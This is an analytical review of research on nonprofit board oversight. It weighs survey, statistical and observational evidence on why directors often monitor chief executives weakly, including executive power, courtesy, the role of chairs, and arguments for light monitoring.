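This interest is more likely to affect the interpretation than the raw answers. BoardSource promotes Purpose-Driven Board Leadership, under which directors put the organisation's purpose ahead of the organisation itself. In its 2023 data, organisations that prioritised purpose in their decisions reported a more positive impact from their boards. The approach may improve boards, but leaders who believe in it may also think well of a board that practises it. BoardSource's *Leading with Intent* (2017) acknowledges that the survey measures only perceptions of a board's impact, not its effectiveness objectively, so BoardSource can't distinguish between these explanations.

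BoardSource is open about its methods and their limits. For 2023 it also published a data book with the full set of responses, which its *Introducing a Series of Focused Briefs* offers to readers who want to examine the data. This lets others check BoardSource's interpretations, but it doesn't correct any bias in who chose to answer.

### Chief executives as judges of their supervisors

Chief executives see more of the board than almost anyone else outside it. They know whether directors have read the papers and what they ask in meetings. But chief executives and directors may disagree about what good supervision is. One chief executive may give a high grade to a director who keeps asking for the data behind a report, and another may find the same director a nuisance. Promising confidentiality would make people less afraid to answer honestly, but it wouldn't settle disagreements about what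 they are grading.

Surveys of business corporations show how much ratings of boards depend on the respondent's job. Fortune's *CEOs and CFOs disagree on how effective their boards are* (2023) describes a survey by PwC and The Conference Board in which only 29 percent of executives rated their directors' performance excellent or good. Chief executives were much more positive than finance chiefs, heads of human resources and other senior managers. Fortune's explanation is that chief executives have more one-to-one meetings with directors and know more about the board's work. In the latest edition, PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), the share had risen to 41 percent, and the executives closest to the board were again the most confident.

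Greater knowledge could produce this pattern, but so could a closer relationship, or a chief executive's reluctance to criticise people they work with directly and may have helped to choose. The ratings alone can't separate these explanations. The 2021 edition of Leading with Intent has a similar ambiguity, since chief executives who rated the chair highly also rated the board highly. A good chair may well improve a board, but some chief executives may have been rating their relationship with the chair.

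Nonprofit chief executives seem to rate their boards lower than chairs do. Leading Edge, an organisation that works with Jewish nonprofits, surveyed 62 boards and received answers from 63 chairs, 59 chief executives and 1,180 individual members, according to *Board talent is talent, too*, an opinion piece in eJewishPhilanthropy by Leading Edge's treasurer. eJewishPhilanthropy's *Leading Edge survey of Jewish nonprofit board members finds wide gaps* reports that 81 percent of chairs but only 64 percent of chief executives rated the board's overall effectiveness favourably. Ninety-five percent of chairs thought board meetings were a productive use of time, compared with 68 percent of chief executives. Ordinary members generally fell between the two.

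So chief executives seem to flatter their boards less than chairs do, which is mildly reassuring about the BoardSource grades, but the chief executives could still be wrong. When asked whether the board met its fundraising obligations, 61 percent of chairs said yes, compared with only 38 percent of chief executives. This should be one of the easier questions to check, so either many of them were mistaken or they had different ideas of what the obligations were. Their grades for oversight, which is vaguer, deserve even less trust.

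Questions about specific events avoid some of these difficulties. CompassPoint, a nonprofit that supports nonprofit leaders, reported in *Daring to Lead* (2011) that nearly half of boards had not reviewed their chief executive's performance in the past year. Chief executives can answer this question reliably because they know whether anyone reviewed them and don't have to judge how well the board works. Failing to review the chief executive is also harder to excuse than weak programme monitoring, because directors may need time and expertise to judge a programme but can arrange a yearly performance review without much of either.

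The finding is 15 years old, and some of those boards may have reviewed their chief executives every other year or given them regular informal feedback. The finding also doesn't show how thorough the other half's reviews were.

Leading Edge's results on succession also concern a matter of fact, whether a plan exists. Only 8 percent of those surveyed had a succession plan for the chief executive and 11 percent had one for emergencies, compared with about a third of other nonprofits. A board that doesn't know who would take over may find it harder to dismiss a chief executive, even if it has been watching closely.

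## What directors say about their own boards, and how executives steer them

Most of the survey answers described so far came from chief executives, who were rating their own supervisors. Directors are not neutral either, because they are rating themselves and their colleagues, but they know things a chief executive can only guess at, such as how they spend their time and how far they trust the reports they read. Larcker and Meehan at Stanford asked directors for their opinions of their boards. Oster and O'Regan used answers from directors in New York City to test one explanation of weak oversight, that chief executives use their power to turn boards towards fundraising and away from monitoring.

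### What directors doubt

In autumn 2014, Stanford's business school worked with BoardSource and GuideStar, which publishes information on nonprofits, to survey 924 nonprofit directors. Larcker and Meehan (2015), in *2015 Survey on Board of Directors of Nonprofit Organizations*, don't explain how they recruited the directors or how many of those invited replied, so it is safest to treat this as a convenience sample. Like BoardSource's samples, it leans towards larger organisations, since only 35 percent had a budget of $500,000 or less.

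Thirty-two percent of the directors were not satisfied with their board's ability to evaluate whether the organisation was achieving its mission. Ninety-two percent of the boards reviewed performance data, but 46 percent of directors had limited confidence that the data measured success fully and accurately. Nearly half of directors did not consider their fellow directors very engaged.

Meehan concluded that most nonprofit boards "fall far short". Rebekah Burch Basinger, who blogs about fundraising and board development, objected in *A deeper look at a new survey of nonprofit boards* (In Trust, 2015) that the survey answers were mostly positive and that the Stanford team had presented them too negatively.

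Basinger has a point about how the team counted. The 32 percent includes 12 percent who were neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, so only 20 percent expressed dissatisfaction. The 46 percent, whom Larcker and Meehan describe as having "little to no confidence" in the data, includes everyone who chose the midpoint of a five-point scale. But her reading is too generous in places. She writes that more than two-thirds of the boards assess themselves every year or two, but according to the directors' answers, the figure is 45 percent.

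The questions about specific practices leave less room for spin, and Larcker and Meehan break them down by the size of the organisation's budget.

| Directors reporting that the board or organisation... | All | Budget up to $500,000 | Budget of $5 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| has no audit committee | 42% | 72% | 12% |
| sets no yearly performance targets for the chief executive | 39% | 51% | 22% |
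| never formally reviews the chief executive | 14% | 26% | 2% |
| does not compare its performance with similar organisations | 57% | 74% | 35% |
| never evaluates the board's own performance | 36% | 46% | 21% |
| has no succession plan for the chief executive | 69% | 76% | 52% |

Small organisations account for many of the poor results. A charity with a budget of $150,000 may not need an audit committee, and 30 percent of the small organisations did not pay their chief executive. The large organisations did better on every question, but more than a fifth set no targets for the chief executive, and about half had no succession plan.

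Seventy-four percent of the directors said their board formally reviewed the chief executive at least once a year, compared with just over half of boards in CompassPoint's 2011 study, which relied on chief executives' answers. The two groups of organisations differed, which may explain the gap. It is also possible that some directors count a conversation as a formal review when the chief executive would not.

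### Satisfied without a target

Despite their doubts about their boards, 87 percent of the directors were satisfied with the chief executive's performance, including 63 percent who were very satisfied. Since 39 percent of boards set no targets for the chief executive, at least 26 percent of the directors must have been satisfied with a chief executive who had no targets from the board.

This matters because a board that sets a target commits to a standard before anyone knows the result. If a shelter's board decides in January that the shelter should move 200 people into permanent housing, and it moves 90, the directors have to discuss the shortfall even if they like the chief executive. Without a target, they decide in December what counted as a good year, probably after hearing the chief executive's account. They may well judge the year correctly, but their satisfaction is weak evidence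 of good performance, because nothing obliged them to notice a bad result.

The directors may also have good reason to be satisfied with their chief executives. Boards dismiss some of the chief executives they dislike, so the remaining ones should be fairly popular. Twelve percent of the directors said their board had asked a chief executive to leave in the past ten years. Targets can be bad, especially when a mission is hard to measure, and a director who regularly talks to staff and clients may judge a chief executive well without any. A researcher trying to separate deserved satisfaction from habit would need to check directors' satisfaction against the organisation's results, on boards with and without targets. Larcker and Meehan published no such comparison.

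Meehan's explanation is social. He told Lynch (2015), who wrote about the survey for the business school, that people don't like to hold themselves accountable and don't want to stand out by admitting they haven't understood something. *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, an essay based on its author's experience with boards, describes a related problem. The whole board is responsible for the organisation, but it is often unclear what any one director is responsible for, so at crucial moments each may wait for another to act. Both explanations are plausible, and both would also apply to a board of very able people, since neither depends on directors being lazy or unqualified.

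In the same survey, 45 percent of the directors said their organisation required them to fundraise. Larcker and Meehan report that 90 percent of this group considered fundraising at least as important as their other duties. This somewhat overstates the answers, because the 90 percent includes directors who chose the middle of a scale that ran from "not at all important" to "the most important". Still, the average answer was 3.8 out of 5, so fundraising was clearly more than a side task for most of them. Donatiello, who worked on the survey, warned that fundraising should not distract directors from making sure that the organisation is well managed.

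### How executives may turn boards to fundraising

Directors may focus on fundraising because the organisation needs money or because they enjoy it. Sharon Oster of Yale and Katherine O'Regan of New York University examined whether the chief executive encourages it because a board busy raising money has less time to check management.

Their evidence comes from nonprofits in New York City. *Governance Practices Among Nonprofit Organizations Contracting with New York City* (Oster, Millstein and O'Regan, 2001) describes a survey of the executive directors of more than 400 organisations with city contracts and more than 4,000 of their board members. With an average of about ten board members per organisation, the researchers could compare members of the same board as well as members of different boards. Ostrower and BoardSource could not compare members of the same board, because one person answered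 for the whole board in nearly all of their data.

O'Regan and Oster could not measure executive power by counting the managers on each board, as researchers do for business corporations, because nonprofit boards have too few. According to Ruvinksy, they instead treated a board as less independent if the executive director had a vote on it or formally took part in nominating new members.

Members of the more independent boards spent more time checking finances and management. Oster and O'Regan (2002) write in the working paper *Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?* that their results support a model in which the executive uses power to push the board towards fundraising "in place of monitoring activity". In the abstract of the journal version, which has the same title, they claim only "some evidence" that executives "may use their power" in this way. Both abstracts give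 the direction of the difference in monitoring time but not its size, which could be an hour a year or an hour a week.

An executive director who helps to nominate new board members could suggest people with money and contacts. One who is also a voting member could steer discussion toward fundraising events, and other directors may find it awkward to question a colleague. Executives could do all this in good faith, since most charities need the money and most executives would rather have the board's help than be questioned by it.

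If fundraising does take directors' time away from monitoring, any other absorbing and respectable task could too. The OpenAI Foundation has so much money that its board has little reason to hold fundraisers, but deciding how to give the money away might have the same effect. This is an extrapolation that O'Regan and Oster did not test.

### What a comparison within the same board can show

O'Regan and Oster also used fixed effects, a method that compares directors only with others on the same board. This controls for differences between boards that are hard to measure, such as their traditions, the organisation's finances or the chair's personality. If long-serving directors monitor more, this could be because long service makes people better at the job, or because well-run organisations both keep their directors longer and expect more of them. Comparing long-serving and new directors on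 the same board rules out the second explanation.

A simple version of the calculation looks like this:

M = a + b × x + e

Here M is the time a director spends on monitoring, x is a trait of that director, such as years of service, and b is the effect of that trait. The term a covers everything that members of the same board share, and it varies by board. The term e covers whatever else affects the individual director. The researcher subtracts the board's average from each director's figures, which removes a because it is the same for everyone on the board. The researcher can then estimate b from the remaining differences between directors.

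With this method, O'Regan and Oster found no systematic relationship between directors' personal demographics and their performance. Length of service and membership of several boards did seem to matter. The findings therefore offer little support for changing a board's demographic mix to improve its oversight, though there may be other good reasons to change it.

But the same method can't test the finding about executive power. Whether the executive director has a vote is the same for every member of a board, so it is part of *a* and disappears in the subtraction. Estimating the vote's effect requires comparing organisations, and the hidden differences between them, which fixed effects would remove, can bias the estimate. The result on executive power therefore doesn't have the extra credibility of the within-board comparisons.

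### Other explanations for the pattern

Directors may simply choose the work they like. Someone who enjoys raising money and finds accounts dull might prefer a board where a strong executive handles the accounts. The executive would then have power and the board would concentrate on fundraising, without either having pushed the other into it. The demographic result doesn't rule this out, because two directors of the same age, sex and background can have different tastes.

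As with Ostrower's finding on voting chief executives, causation may also run the other way, with a passive board leading to a powerful executive. Or an organisation short of money may need both a forceful executive and a board of fundraisers.

Government funding could also explain some of the apparent effect of executives' power, if heavily funded organisations tend to give their executives more or less formal power. All of these organisations had city contracts, but they depended on public money to different degrees. In *Does Government Funding Alter Nonprofit Governance?*, O'Regan and Oster found that board practices among the city's contractors differed significantly with the level of government funding. They point out that an agency can influence a board's practices both when it chooses contractors and after it signs the contract. A regression can adjust for the level of funding, but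 not for every way in which a city agency treats its contractors differently.

Ostrower's national survey partly supports the executive-power explanation, because she also found less financial oversight on boards where the chief executive had a vote. But O'Regan and Oster's account would also predict more fundraising on those boards, which Ostrower did not find. Her result on boards that recruit for fundraising ability fits their account better, although it doesn't show who decided to recruit that way.

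The link between an executive's formal power and weaker financial oversight is fairly credible, because it appeared in the answers of both New York directors and chief executives nationwide. The claim that executives weaken oversight by steering boards into fundraising is plausible but unproven. The best test would be to follow boards that give their executive a vote or take it away, and see whether the same directors then spend their time differently.

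A vote and a part in nominations are only the formal signs of an executive's power, and an executive with neither may still write every paper the board reads. *Board Capture in the Nonprofit Sector?* (2025) uses a sign that doesn't depend on the bylaws. Its abstract describes a captured board as one under which the executive stays longer despite poor financial results, and suggests that directors' lack of expertise and the nature of their supervision may contribute. This definition is useful because it concerns whether a board acts on bad news, which neither a time diary nor a rating can reveal.

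### Do executives want less oversight?

For *What Nonprofit Executives Want and What They Get from Board Members*, Kelly LeRoux and Julie Langer surveyed 241 executive directors about how involved they wanted their boards to be and how involved the boards were. If executives deliberately steered their boards away from monitoring, they would probably say, at least in a confidential survey, that they wanted less of it.

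LeRoux and Langer grouped the board's work into two areas. Administration and management included hiring, dealing with stakeholders and designing how the organisation operates. Mission-setting and oversight included developing strategy, overseeing the budget and evaluating the organisation's accomplishments. Boards behaved much as executives wished in administration and management, but less so in mission-setting and oversight. Executives presumably wanted boards to be more involved than they were, since LeRoux and Langer start from evidence that boards often fall short of the ideal and ask whether they meet executives' expectations.

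That reading counts against the idea that executives keep willing directors away from the accounts. But mission-setting and oversight is a broad category. An executive can want the board's help with strategy without wanting directors to investigate a failed programme, and an average would hide the difference. Executives also know that they are supposed to welcome oversight, so they may overstate how much they want it. And a board could drift towards fundraising under a powerful executive who never intended it.

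LeRoux and Langer found a smaller mismatch in more stable and professionalised organisations. It was greater for female executives than for male ones, and greater in organisations that relied more on government funding. Perhaps boards leave oversight to the government agency that funds the organisation, and executives notice the gap. If so, O'Regan and Oster's results, which come from city contractors, might not hold for organisations with other sources of income.

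### Chairs who work with the person they supervise

The board chair is the director best placed to resist an executive's steering, since the chair usually runs the meetings and deals with the executive between them. Freiwirth, Hiland and colleagues (2016), in *Voices of Board Chairs*, surveyed 635 current or recent chairs from 42 states for the Alliance for Nonprofit Management, a membership organisation for consultants and others who help nonprofits. They sent the questionnaire to chief executives, directors, consultants and foundation staff, and asked them to pass it on to chairs they knew. This method, called snowball sampling, reaches people who are hard to list, but they may not be typical. Chairs whose chief executive forwarded the survey may have had better relations with management than most.

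About half of the chairs (51 percent) had done nothing specific to prepare for the role. Fifty-five percent had served on the board for three years or less before taking over, and 16 percent for less than a year. Even so, 87 percent felt competent most or all of the time. Their confidence may be justified, since some had experience from other boards. Many chairs went to the chief executive for help, which is sensible because the chief executive knows the organisation best, but it means that some learned how to supervise from the person they were about to supervise. Fifty-eight percent found the chief executive's advice helpful in preparing for the job, compared with 50 percent for the outgoing chair's.

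In a few cases the executive helped choose the chair. One respondent took the post after the previous chair and all the vice chairs quit and the executive director begged for a replacement, because grant applications required a chair. Someone who becomes chair as a favour to the executive will probably be reluctant to question the budget early on.

Chairs saw themselves more as partners than as supervisors. Seventy-three percent said they acted as the chief executive's leadership partner most or all of the time, but only 36 percent said they acted as a supervisor that often. Nineteen percent said they never did. Some of them may have meant that supervision belongs to the whole board, which is legally correct. Others seemed to regard supervision as temporary. One chair wrote that a new chief executive had needed support at first but was taking on more responsibility, so direct supervision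 was "no longer needed".

The chairs' accounts of who controls the agenda are more reassuring. Forty-two percent said they drew it up with the chief executive, 15 percent said they did so alone, and only 16 percent said the chief executive was mainly responsible. Working together is reasonable, because the chief executive knows which decisions are coming up. But a chair with no other source of information may not know what the chief executive has left off the agenda.

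Asked about the balance of power, 63 percent of chairs said they and the chief executive were equally strong, and 19 percent said they had a strong chief executive and a weak board. The second figure is probably too low, because calling one's own board weak takes some candour, and a chair whom the chief executive manages skilfully may not realise it. Freiwirth and colleagues cite a 1992 study that sorted Canadian nonprofit boards by who held power. The most common type was a board dominated by the chief executive.

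## Interviews and observation inside boardrooms

The chairs who answered the Alliance for Nonprofit Management's survey saw themselves more often as the chief executive's partner than as a supervisor. A questionnaire can record that attitude, but not what happens when the chief executive presents a budget that a director doubts. To study that, researchers have interviewed directors at length, sat in on board meetings and, in a few cases, filmed them. Observers can see who sets the agenda, what directors ask and whether they get an answer, and they may learn from interviews afterwards which questions nobody asked.

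These studies cover few boards, and only boards that let a researcher in. For *An Ethnography of Not-for-Profit Board Meetings*, Scallan (2023) corresponded with 58 gatekeepers while seeking access and observed six Irish boards. Boards with something to hide presumably refuse. Field studies can therefore show how weak oversight comes about, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

### How directors understand the job

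Miller (2002), in *The Board as a Monitor of Organizational Activity*, studied how twelve nonprofit boards monitored their organisations. She found that whether and how directors monitored depended partly on how they saw their relationship with the chief executive and what they thought monitoring covered. Two directors on the same board could read the same report and disagree about whether checking it was their job. This suggests that it matters when chairs call themselves partners, though Miller didn't study chairs in particular. Directors may also trust a chief executive because of past performance, and one who has found the chief executive reliable for ten years has some reason to monitor less closely.

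Directors also tended to check what they knew from their own professional or personal experience, and paid less attention to measures of progress towards the mission. Miller connects this with vague rules about accountability and unclear measures of performance. On a literacy charity's board, for example, an accountant might go through the accounts and a lawyer might read the lease, and both would feel diligent without having asked whether the pupils were learning to read. This could help to explain why the chief executives in Ostrower's survey described boards as much more active in overseeing finances than in monitoring programmes. Most boards can find someone who understands accounts, but fewer have a director who can judge the quality of a programme.

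Richard Chait, Thomas Holland and Barbara Taylor interviewed trustees and presidents at 22 colleges for *The Effective Board of Trustees* (1991). They identified six kinds of competence that distinguished strong boards from weak ones, such as understanding the institution's culture and thinking strategically. By 1996 they were gloomier, and called effective governance by a nonprofit board a "rare and unnatural act". The same passage, which Sasso (2003) quotes at the start of *Searching for Trust in the Not-for-Profit Boardroom*, describes the board's task as harnessing the collective efforts of accomplished individuals.

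Scholars often repeat the phrase, but it is an expert judgement and not a measured frequency. Chait and Taylor worked on improving boards as consultants as well as researchers, as they wrote with William Ryan in Nonprofit Quarterly, and boards that hire consultants may have more problems than most. "Unnatural" is easier to defend than "rare". A board brings together people who are successful elsewhere, gives them a few meetings a year and expects them to act as a group, so recruiting able individuals may not be enough. (Chait, Ryan and Taylor later argued that the underlying problem is a lack of purpose.)

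Around 1990, Robert Herman and Richard Heimovics studied whom people hold responsible for what happens in a nonprofit. They used the critical-incident method, asking chief executives, board presidents and senior staff about specific events that went notably well or badly instead of asking for general opinions. The participants treated the chief executive as responsible for the outcomes, although the law gives final authority to the board.

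This view may be accurate, since the chief executive works full time on problems that directors see a few times a year. It doesn't show that the boards had no influence. But it could weaken monitoring even where it is accurate. If everyone expects the chief executive to make things turn out well, a director who questions a plan may seem to be interfering in someone else's work.

### When monitors are also friends

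*Breaches in the Boardroom* (Golden-Biddle and Rao, 1997) is a detailed qualitative study of the directors and top managers of one large nonprofit, which they call Medlay. Medlay's members believed that volunteers ran it and that it was a family of friends, so directors saw themselves as both vigilant monitors and supportive colleagues.

The directors could usually act both as volunteers in charge of the organisation and as friends. Then some of them examined the budget and objected to items that included "lavish" travel expenses. The others had to choose between criticising the managers, as their role required, and avoiding a conflict among friends. An influential group of directors and top managers settled the matter with what Golden-Biddle and Rao call face-saving strategies, which let directors feel they had been vigilant while reaffirming that everyone was cooperating.

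The Medlay directors noticed the spending and raised it despite their friendship. Friendship affected what happened next, when the group put its effort into repairing relations. A survey could easily have missed this, because a director who felt vigilant afterwards would probably have reported that the board actively oversaw the budget. Medlay is only one organisation, though, and its unusually strong idea of itself as a family may have made the conflict sharper than it would be elsewhere.

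### What researchers saw in meetings

Watson, Husband and Ireland (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’*, reviewed studies in which researchers had watched boards meet, mostly at nonprofits and public bodies in Britain, Australia and Canada. Most of these studies found that the boards tended to be passive.

Watson and colleagues treat a 1995 study by Peck as typical. Peck, a manager at a British National Health Service (NHS) trust, observed 15 meetings of its board over 18 months. The board spent most of its time receiving information and approving proposals. Challenges to the executives took up about 5 percent of the time, though Peck thought they had a disproportionately large effect. He also left out the confidential part of the meetings, where some of the harder questions might have come up.

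Parker had an even closer view, because he was a director of both of the Australian professional associations he studied. He served for a year before starting his research and then observed the boards for two years. According to Watson and colleagues, he noted a tendency towards "passive acceptance" of committees' recommendations, or "mild questioning". The meetings were informal and full of humour, which helped directors to disagree without falling out but sometimes seemed to hold them back from pursuing an issue.

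Other observers saw more active boards. Freeman and Peck watched an NHS board that, when discussing strategy items, spent about a quarter of the time challenging or amending what it was given. Nicholson, Pugliese and Bezemer (2017) filmed meetings of two boards and found that the outside directors both challenged and supported the managers. An earlier paper by the same team, Pugliese, Nicholson and Bezemer (2014), describes filming three meetings at each of two Australian companies. Watson and colleagues report from this team's work that meetings tended to become "information sessions" when an item got too little time or a few people dominated. The amount of discussion varied from item to item on the same board, so sorting boards into active and passive ones is too simple.

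A board can also discuss the right data and do little with them. In research published in 2016, Freeman and colleagues observed four meetings at each of four NHS trusts to see how directors handled infection-control figures. Only one board connected the figures to efforts to reduce infections. Responses at the other trusts included assigning blame, dismissing targets as unrealistic, and reclassifying targets from amber to green, which removed the requirement for outside scrutiny. All four boards appeared to follow accepted standards of governance, and their minutes would have shown that they had considered patient safety.

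In *Too Unsafe to Monitor?*, Veltrop, Bezemer and colleagues give the fullest account of what happens when directors disagree with a chief executive. In 2013 and 2014 they filmed seven meetings at five member-based Australian financial institutions, including three credit unions. They also interviewed 39 outside directors and five executives. In more than 17 hours of film they found 16 substantial disagreements with the chief executive, which lasted a little over eight minutes on average and took up roughly an eighth of the footage.

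Outside directors are supposed to bring different views, which should force the chief executive to explain things. At three of the institutions this mostly worked. One of their boards spent 24 minutes discussing whether to hire a consultant the chief executive wanted. Every director took part, and they reached an agreement. At the other two institutions, disagreement often made directors stop asking the chief executive for information. Once, the chair rejected the chief executive's explanation for poor financial results, and the directors began arguing with each other. Two withdrew from the discussion, and the board had not decided anything after nearly half an hour.

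Veltrop and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the chair. The chairs of the three better-functioning boards asked each director for an opinion and held back their own. Of the other two chairs, one gave little guidance and the other dominated the discussion. A director on the board whose chair gave little guidance told the interviewers that "no one wants to really raise things". A survey of 310 outside directors on 64 Dutch boards supported the same explanation, that directors monitor less when they expect colleagues to punish them for speaking up.

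This complicates the story from Medlay, because it suggests that directors may fall silent on a quarrelsome board as well as on a friendly one. Choosing more combative directors might therefore not improve monitoring unless the chair can handle them. The evidence on chairs is only suggestive. The five institutions had asked the researchers to review their boards, so they may not be typical, and a company in trouble could easily have both angrier meetings and a chair who struggles to run them.

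### How a rubber-stamp board forms

The Philanthropist's *Improving board performance* describes a rubber-stamp board as one that only ratifies the chief executive's recommendations, without meaningful debate. No study here followed a board through the whole process of becoming a rubber stamp, so the sequence below combines parts of the process that researchers saw on different boards.

Weak oversight may begin with recruitment, when a chief executive suggests new directors who already know and like the person they are supposed to supervise. The evidence for this is mostly self-reported. At the legal-services nonprofit that Peppiatt studied, 45 percent of the directors who answered his survey believed that the executive director nominated new members, although the bylaws gave that job to a committee. The statistical work on New York nonprofits also used a chief executive's formal role in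 nominations as a sign of executive power. But nobody in these studies watched a chief executive choose directors for their docility, and there is direct evidence that some boards work differently. The two boards in Parker's *Internal Governance in the Nonprofit Boardroom* managed the recruitment and rotation of their members themselves.

Boards can also become uniform without management's influence. Most of Massachusetts General Hospital's twelve trustees in 1931 were listed in the Social Register, a directory of prominent American families, and so were most of its twelve trustees in 1991 (Abzug and Simonoff, 2004, *Nonprofit Trusteeship in Different Contexts*). Directors who choose their successors from their own circle could be just as reluctant to embarrass each other.

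Researchers have observed chief executives controlling what directors know. Maitlis spent two years studying two British symphony orchestras and attended 37 meetings of their boards and committees. According to Watson and colleagues, she identified four ways in which chief executives gained influence: they used key relationships, managed impressions, managed information and protected their formal authority. Influential chief executives shared "just enough and at just the right times" to remain better informed than anyone else without making directors uneasy.

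A director on such a board would feel well informed and might say so in a survey. The information could also be accurate, but the chief executive, whom the directors supervise, decides which facts they receive and when. Maitlis observed this behaviour in only two orchestras, but any chief executive can do the same when directors have no other source.

Courtesy then makes it harder to ask about whatever is missing. Golden-Biddle and Rao documented face-saving at Medlay, Parker noticed humour softening criticism, and Scallan observed chairs and chief executives managing other people's emotions in meetings. Researchers can watch a group smooth over a dispute, but to learn about questions that directors decide not to ask, they depend on interviews like those by Veltrop and colleagues, in which directors described being reluctant to speak. Attributing a particular director's silence to courtesy,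 rather than to agreement or boredom, is partly an inference.

Finally, the board receives a finished proposal and approves it, which Peck and Parker both saw happen repeatedly. By then staff have done the work and a committee may have endorsed the proposal, so a director who objects is asking several people to start again. The insider's essay *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* describes a similar pattern, in which boards rarely vote except on matters that feel like a formality. If no objection ever succeeds, directors have little reason to prepare one, and the chief executive has little reason to bring proposals earlier. This feedback is plausible, but it is also an inference.

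A board that approves every proposal may still be more than a rubber stamp. The directors may have tested the proposals in committee. A chief executive who expects hard questions may also drop weak proposals before the meeting, so a powerful board could approve nearly everything it saw. To distinguish such a board from a rubber stamp, an observer would have to follow the work between meetings and learn which proposals management abandoned or changed because of the board.

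Some boards have instead become more active over time. A study of 11 NHS bodies in the early 1990s included a new board that at first only received information. Within a year it was challenging managers and helping to make strategy, as its outside directors gained expertise and managers gained confidence in them. In the 1970s, British Steel put workers on its boards, who at first spoke mainly about their own areas but later commented on almost everything. Watson and colleagues point out that these workers had to ask questions because they knew less than the other directors about many items. So directors who know less don't have to be passive, at least if they are willing to show what they don't know.

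### The case for light monitoring

Peppiatt supports his argument for limiting oversight with a case study of an unnamed New York nonprofit that provides legal services to clients who can't pay market prices. He chose it partly because its directors were mostly private-sector lawyers, who could not easily claim they didn't know their duties. The board had between 17 and 22 members in recent years.

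On paper, the board's governance was close to perfect. It met five times a year, sent out papers a week in advance and had seven standing committees. Peppiatt then surveyed the directors, and 60 percent replied, which would be between 10 and 13 people. All of them had read the budget, and 92 percent had read the auditor's report. Their supervision of the executive director was much weaker. More than 45 percent took no part in evaluating her performance, and the same share said they did not know her pay. Of those who said they knew, only 27 percent came within $10,000 of the right figure, and nobody reported asking a question about her pay.

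The organisation nevertheless seemed to do well. Its clients reported satisfaction rates of 97 and 98 percent in two successive years, and it was taking on more projects. Peppiatt concludes that it may not need more oversight, and explains why with a curve relating the level of oversight to how well the organisation fulfils its mission. The curve rises steeply at first, because the organisation needs some oversight to prevent bankruptcy or massive fraud. Above that baseline it rises more slowly, as directors balance the budget and review the executive properly. Past a certain point it falls, because checking crowds out other useful work.

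The argument is somewhat persuasive even for directors who take supervision seriously. At this nonprofit, four officers formed an executive committee that reviewed the executive director on the board's behalf, and it would be wasteful for all the directors to repeat their work. Peppiatt still wants boards to schedule the executive's review as part of their regular business and to let directors see reports on each other's participation. He rejects a proposal by Michael Klausner and Jonathan Small to divide boards by law into governing and non-governing directors. He argues that directors' free time changes over the year, so a board should be able to draw on whoever has time to govern.

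Supervision takes time, and it can also lead a successful executive to leave. In 1997 the Long Wharf Theatre in Connecticut appointed Doug Hughes as artistic director, and the board's president promised him "carte blanche". A later chair, Barbara Pearce, wanted a different arrangement, and Hughes came to feel that she was micromanaging the theatre. He paid off its accumulated deficit and expanded its season from five plays to eight. In 2001 he asked the board to remove Pearce, the board backed her, and he resigned. Sasso, who worked in theatre management for more than a decade, presents this as a collapse of trust that harmed everyone involved. One could also see it as a board declining to let an employee choose its chair.

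But scarce time does not explain all of what Peppiatt found. A director can learn the chief executive's pay in a few minutes by asking, and these directors had found time to read a budget and an audit report. Following earlier writers, Peppiatt also counts the wish to avoid confrontation among the limits on directors' resources. Unlike scarce time, this limit involves little trade-off with other work, because a director who doubts the executive but keeps quiet to avoid an awkward conversation saves almost no time for fundraising. Where reluctance is the cause, a board will monitor less than its members' time allows and will probably be below the best point on Peppiatt's curve.

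The satisfaction figures are also imperfect evidence of success. They came from the organisation's own client surveys, and people who receive legal help they could not otherwise afford are likely to be pleased with it, whether or not it was the best use of the money. Peppiatt acknowledges that the organisation did not use these figures to set goals. Directors who rely on management for evidence that things are going well can't use that evidence to justify not checking management.

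He makes an exception for an organisation in crisis, which may need every director's full attention. This works for a visible crisis, such as the loss of a major grant, but not for a hidden one. In one of the 2013 scandals he opens with, prosecutors accused the executive director of the Metropolitan Council on Jewish Poverty of stealing more than $5 million in a kickback scheme. A board in that position presumably doesn't think there is a crisis, and would need to do a fair amount of monitoring to find out otherwise.

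The value of monitoring also depends on the size of the possible losses. If one more hour of monitoring lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, that hour is worth $1,000 on average when the disaster would cost $1 million, and $10 million when it would cost $10 billion. In the first case, a director with rich friends might do more good by calling them to raise money. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much an hour of a director's attention reduces any risk. Peppiatt's curve also measures benefits to the organisation's mission, so it would leave out harm to outsiders unless the mission covers them.

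Finally, the argument depends on time and expertise being scarce. A small charity has to rely on the hours its volunteers can spare. A rich organisation can pay directors for more of their time, or hire analysts who report to the board rather than the chief executive. Its board might still decide to monitor lightly, but it would need a reason other than lack of time.

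## Chait, Ryan and Taylor's argument that boards lack a purpose

Richard Chait, William Ryan and Barbara Taylor proposed that the job of a director gives capable people too little that seems worth doing. This could explain why directors with an hour to spare don't spend it checking on management, a choice that lack of time can't explain. They made the argument in a 2003 article in Nonprofit Quarterly and developed it in *Governance as Leadership* (2005). In the book, they complain that "board and troubled board have become almost interchangeable", a line quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Nonprofit Board as a Source of Leadership* (2004). Armstrong and Savoie write in *Good Remedy* that no book on nonprofit governance had attracted so much interest since 1991.

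If Chait, Ryan and Taylor are right that boards oversee weakly because they lack a purpose, teaching directors their duties won't make them watch management more closely. Several researchers have studied boards that went through training, so this can be tested, at least roughly.

### Why they rejected the usual diagnosis

The article came out of a BoardSource project with a Harvard research centre to rethink what boards are for. Chait, Ryan and Taylor interviewed board members, chief executives and consultants, reviewed the literature, and borrowed ideas from sociology and the study of organisations. They heard three complaints most often. Some boards had bad group dynamics, with rivalries or a few members dominating the rest. Many directors didn't know what was going on in the organisation and showed little desire to find out. Above all, directors were unsure what their job was. The researchers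 asked 28 governance consultants about their recent work with troubled boards, and 19 described the client's problem as ignorance or confusion about roles and responsibilities.

That diagnosis implies that the problem is easy to fix. The advice literature reduces the job to five functions, which a director can learn in an afternoon.

Chait, Ryan and Taylor doubted that this would help. They asked why, if boards are so important, it takes a whole literature to explain their importance. Dissatisfaction with boards, they pointed out, had persisted through two decades of training and guidebooks. They saw no sign that directors had suddenly become less knowledgeable or intelligent, so something else had probably made directors unsure of their role.

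The first of these is mostly rhetorical, since many important jobs need explaining. The second is stronger, but it rests on a general sense of frustration and not on any measure of whether boards had improved. The consultants' answers are also hard to interpret, because people paid to train boards have some reason to see ignorance as the problem, and the article doesn't explain how the authors chose the 28.

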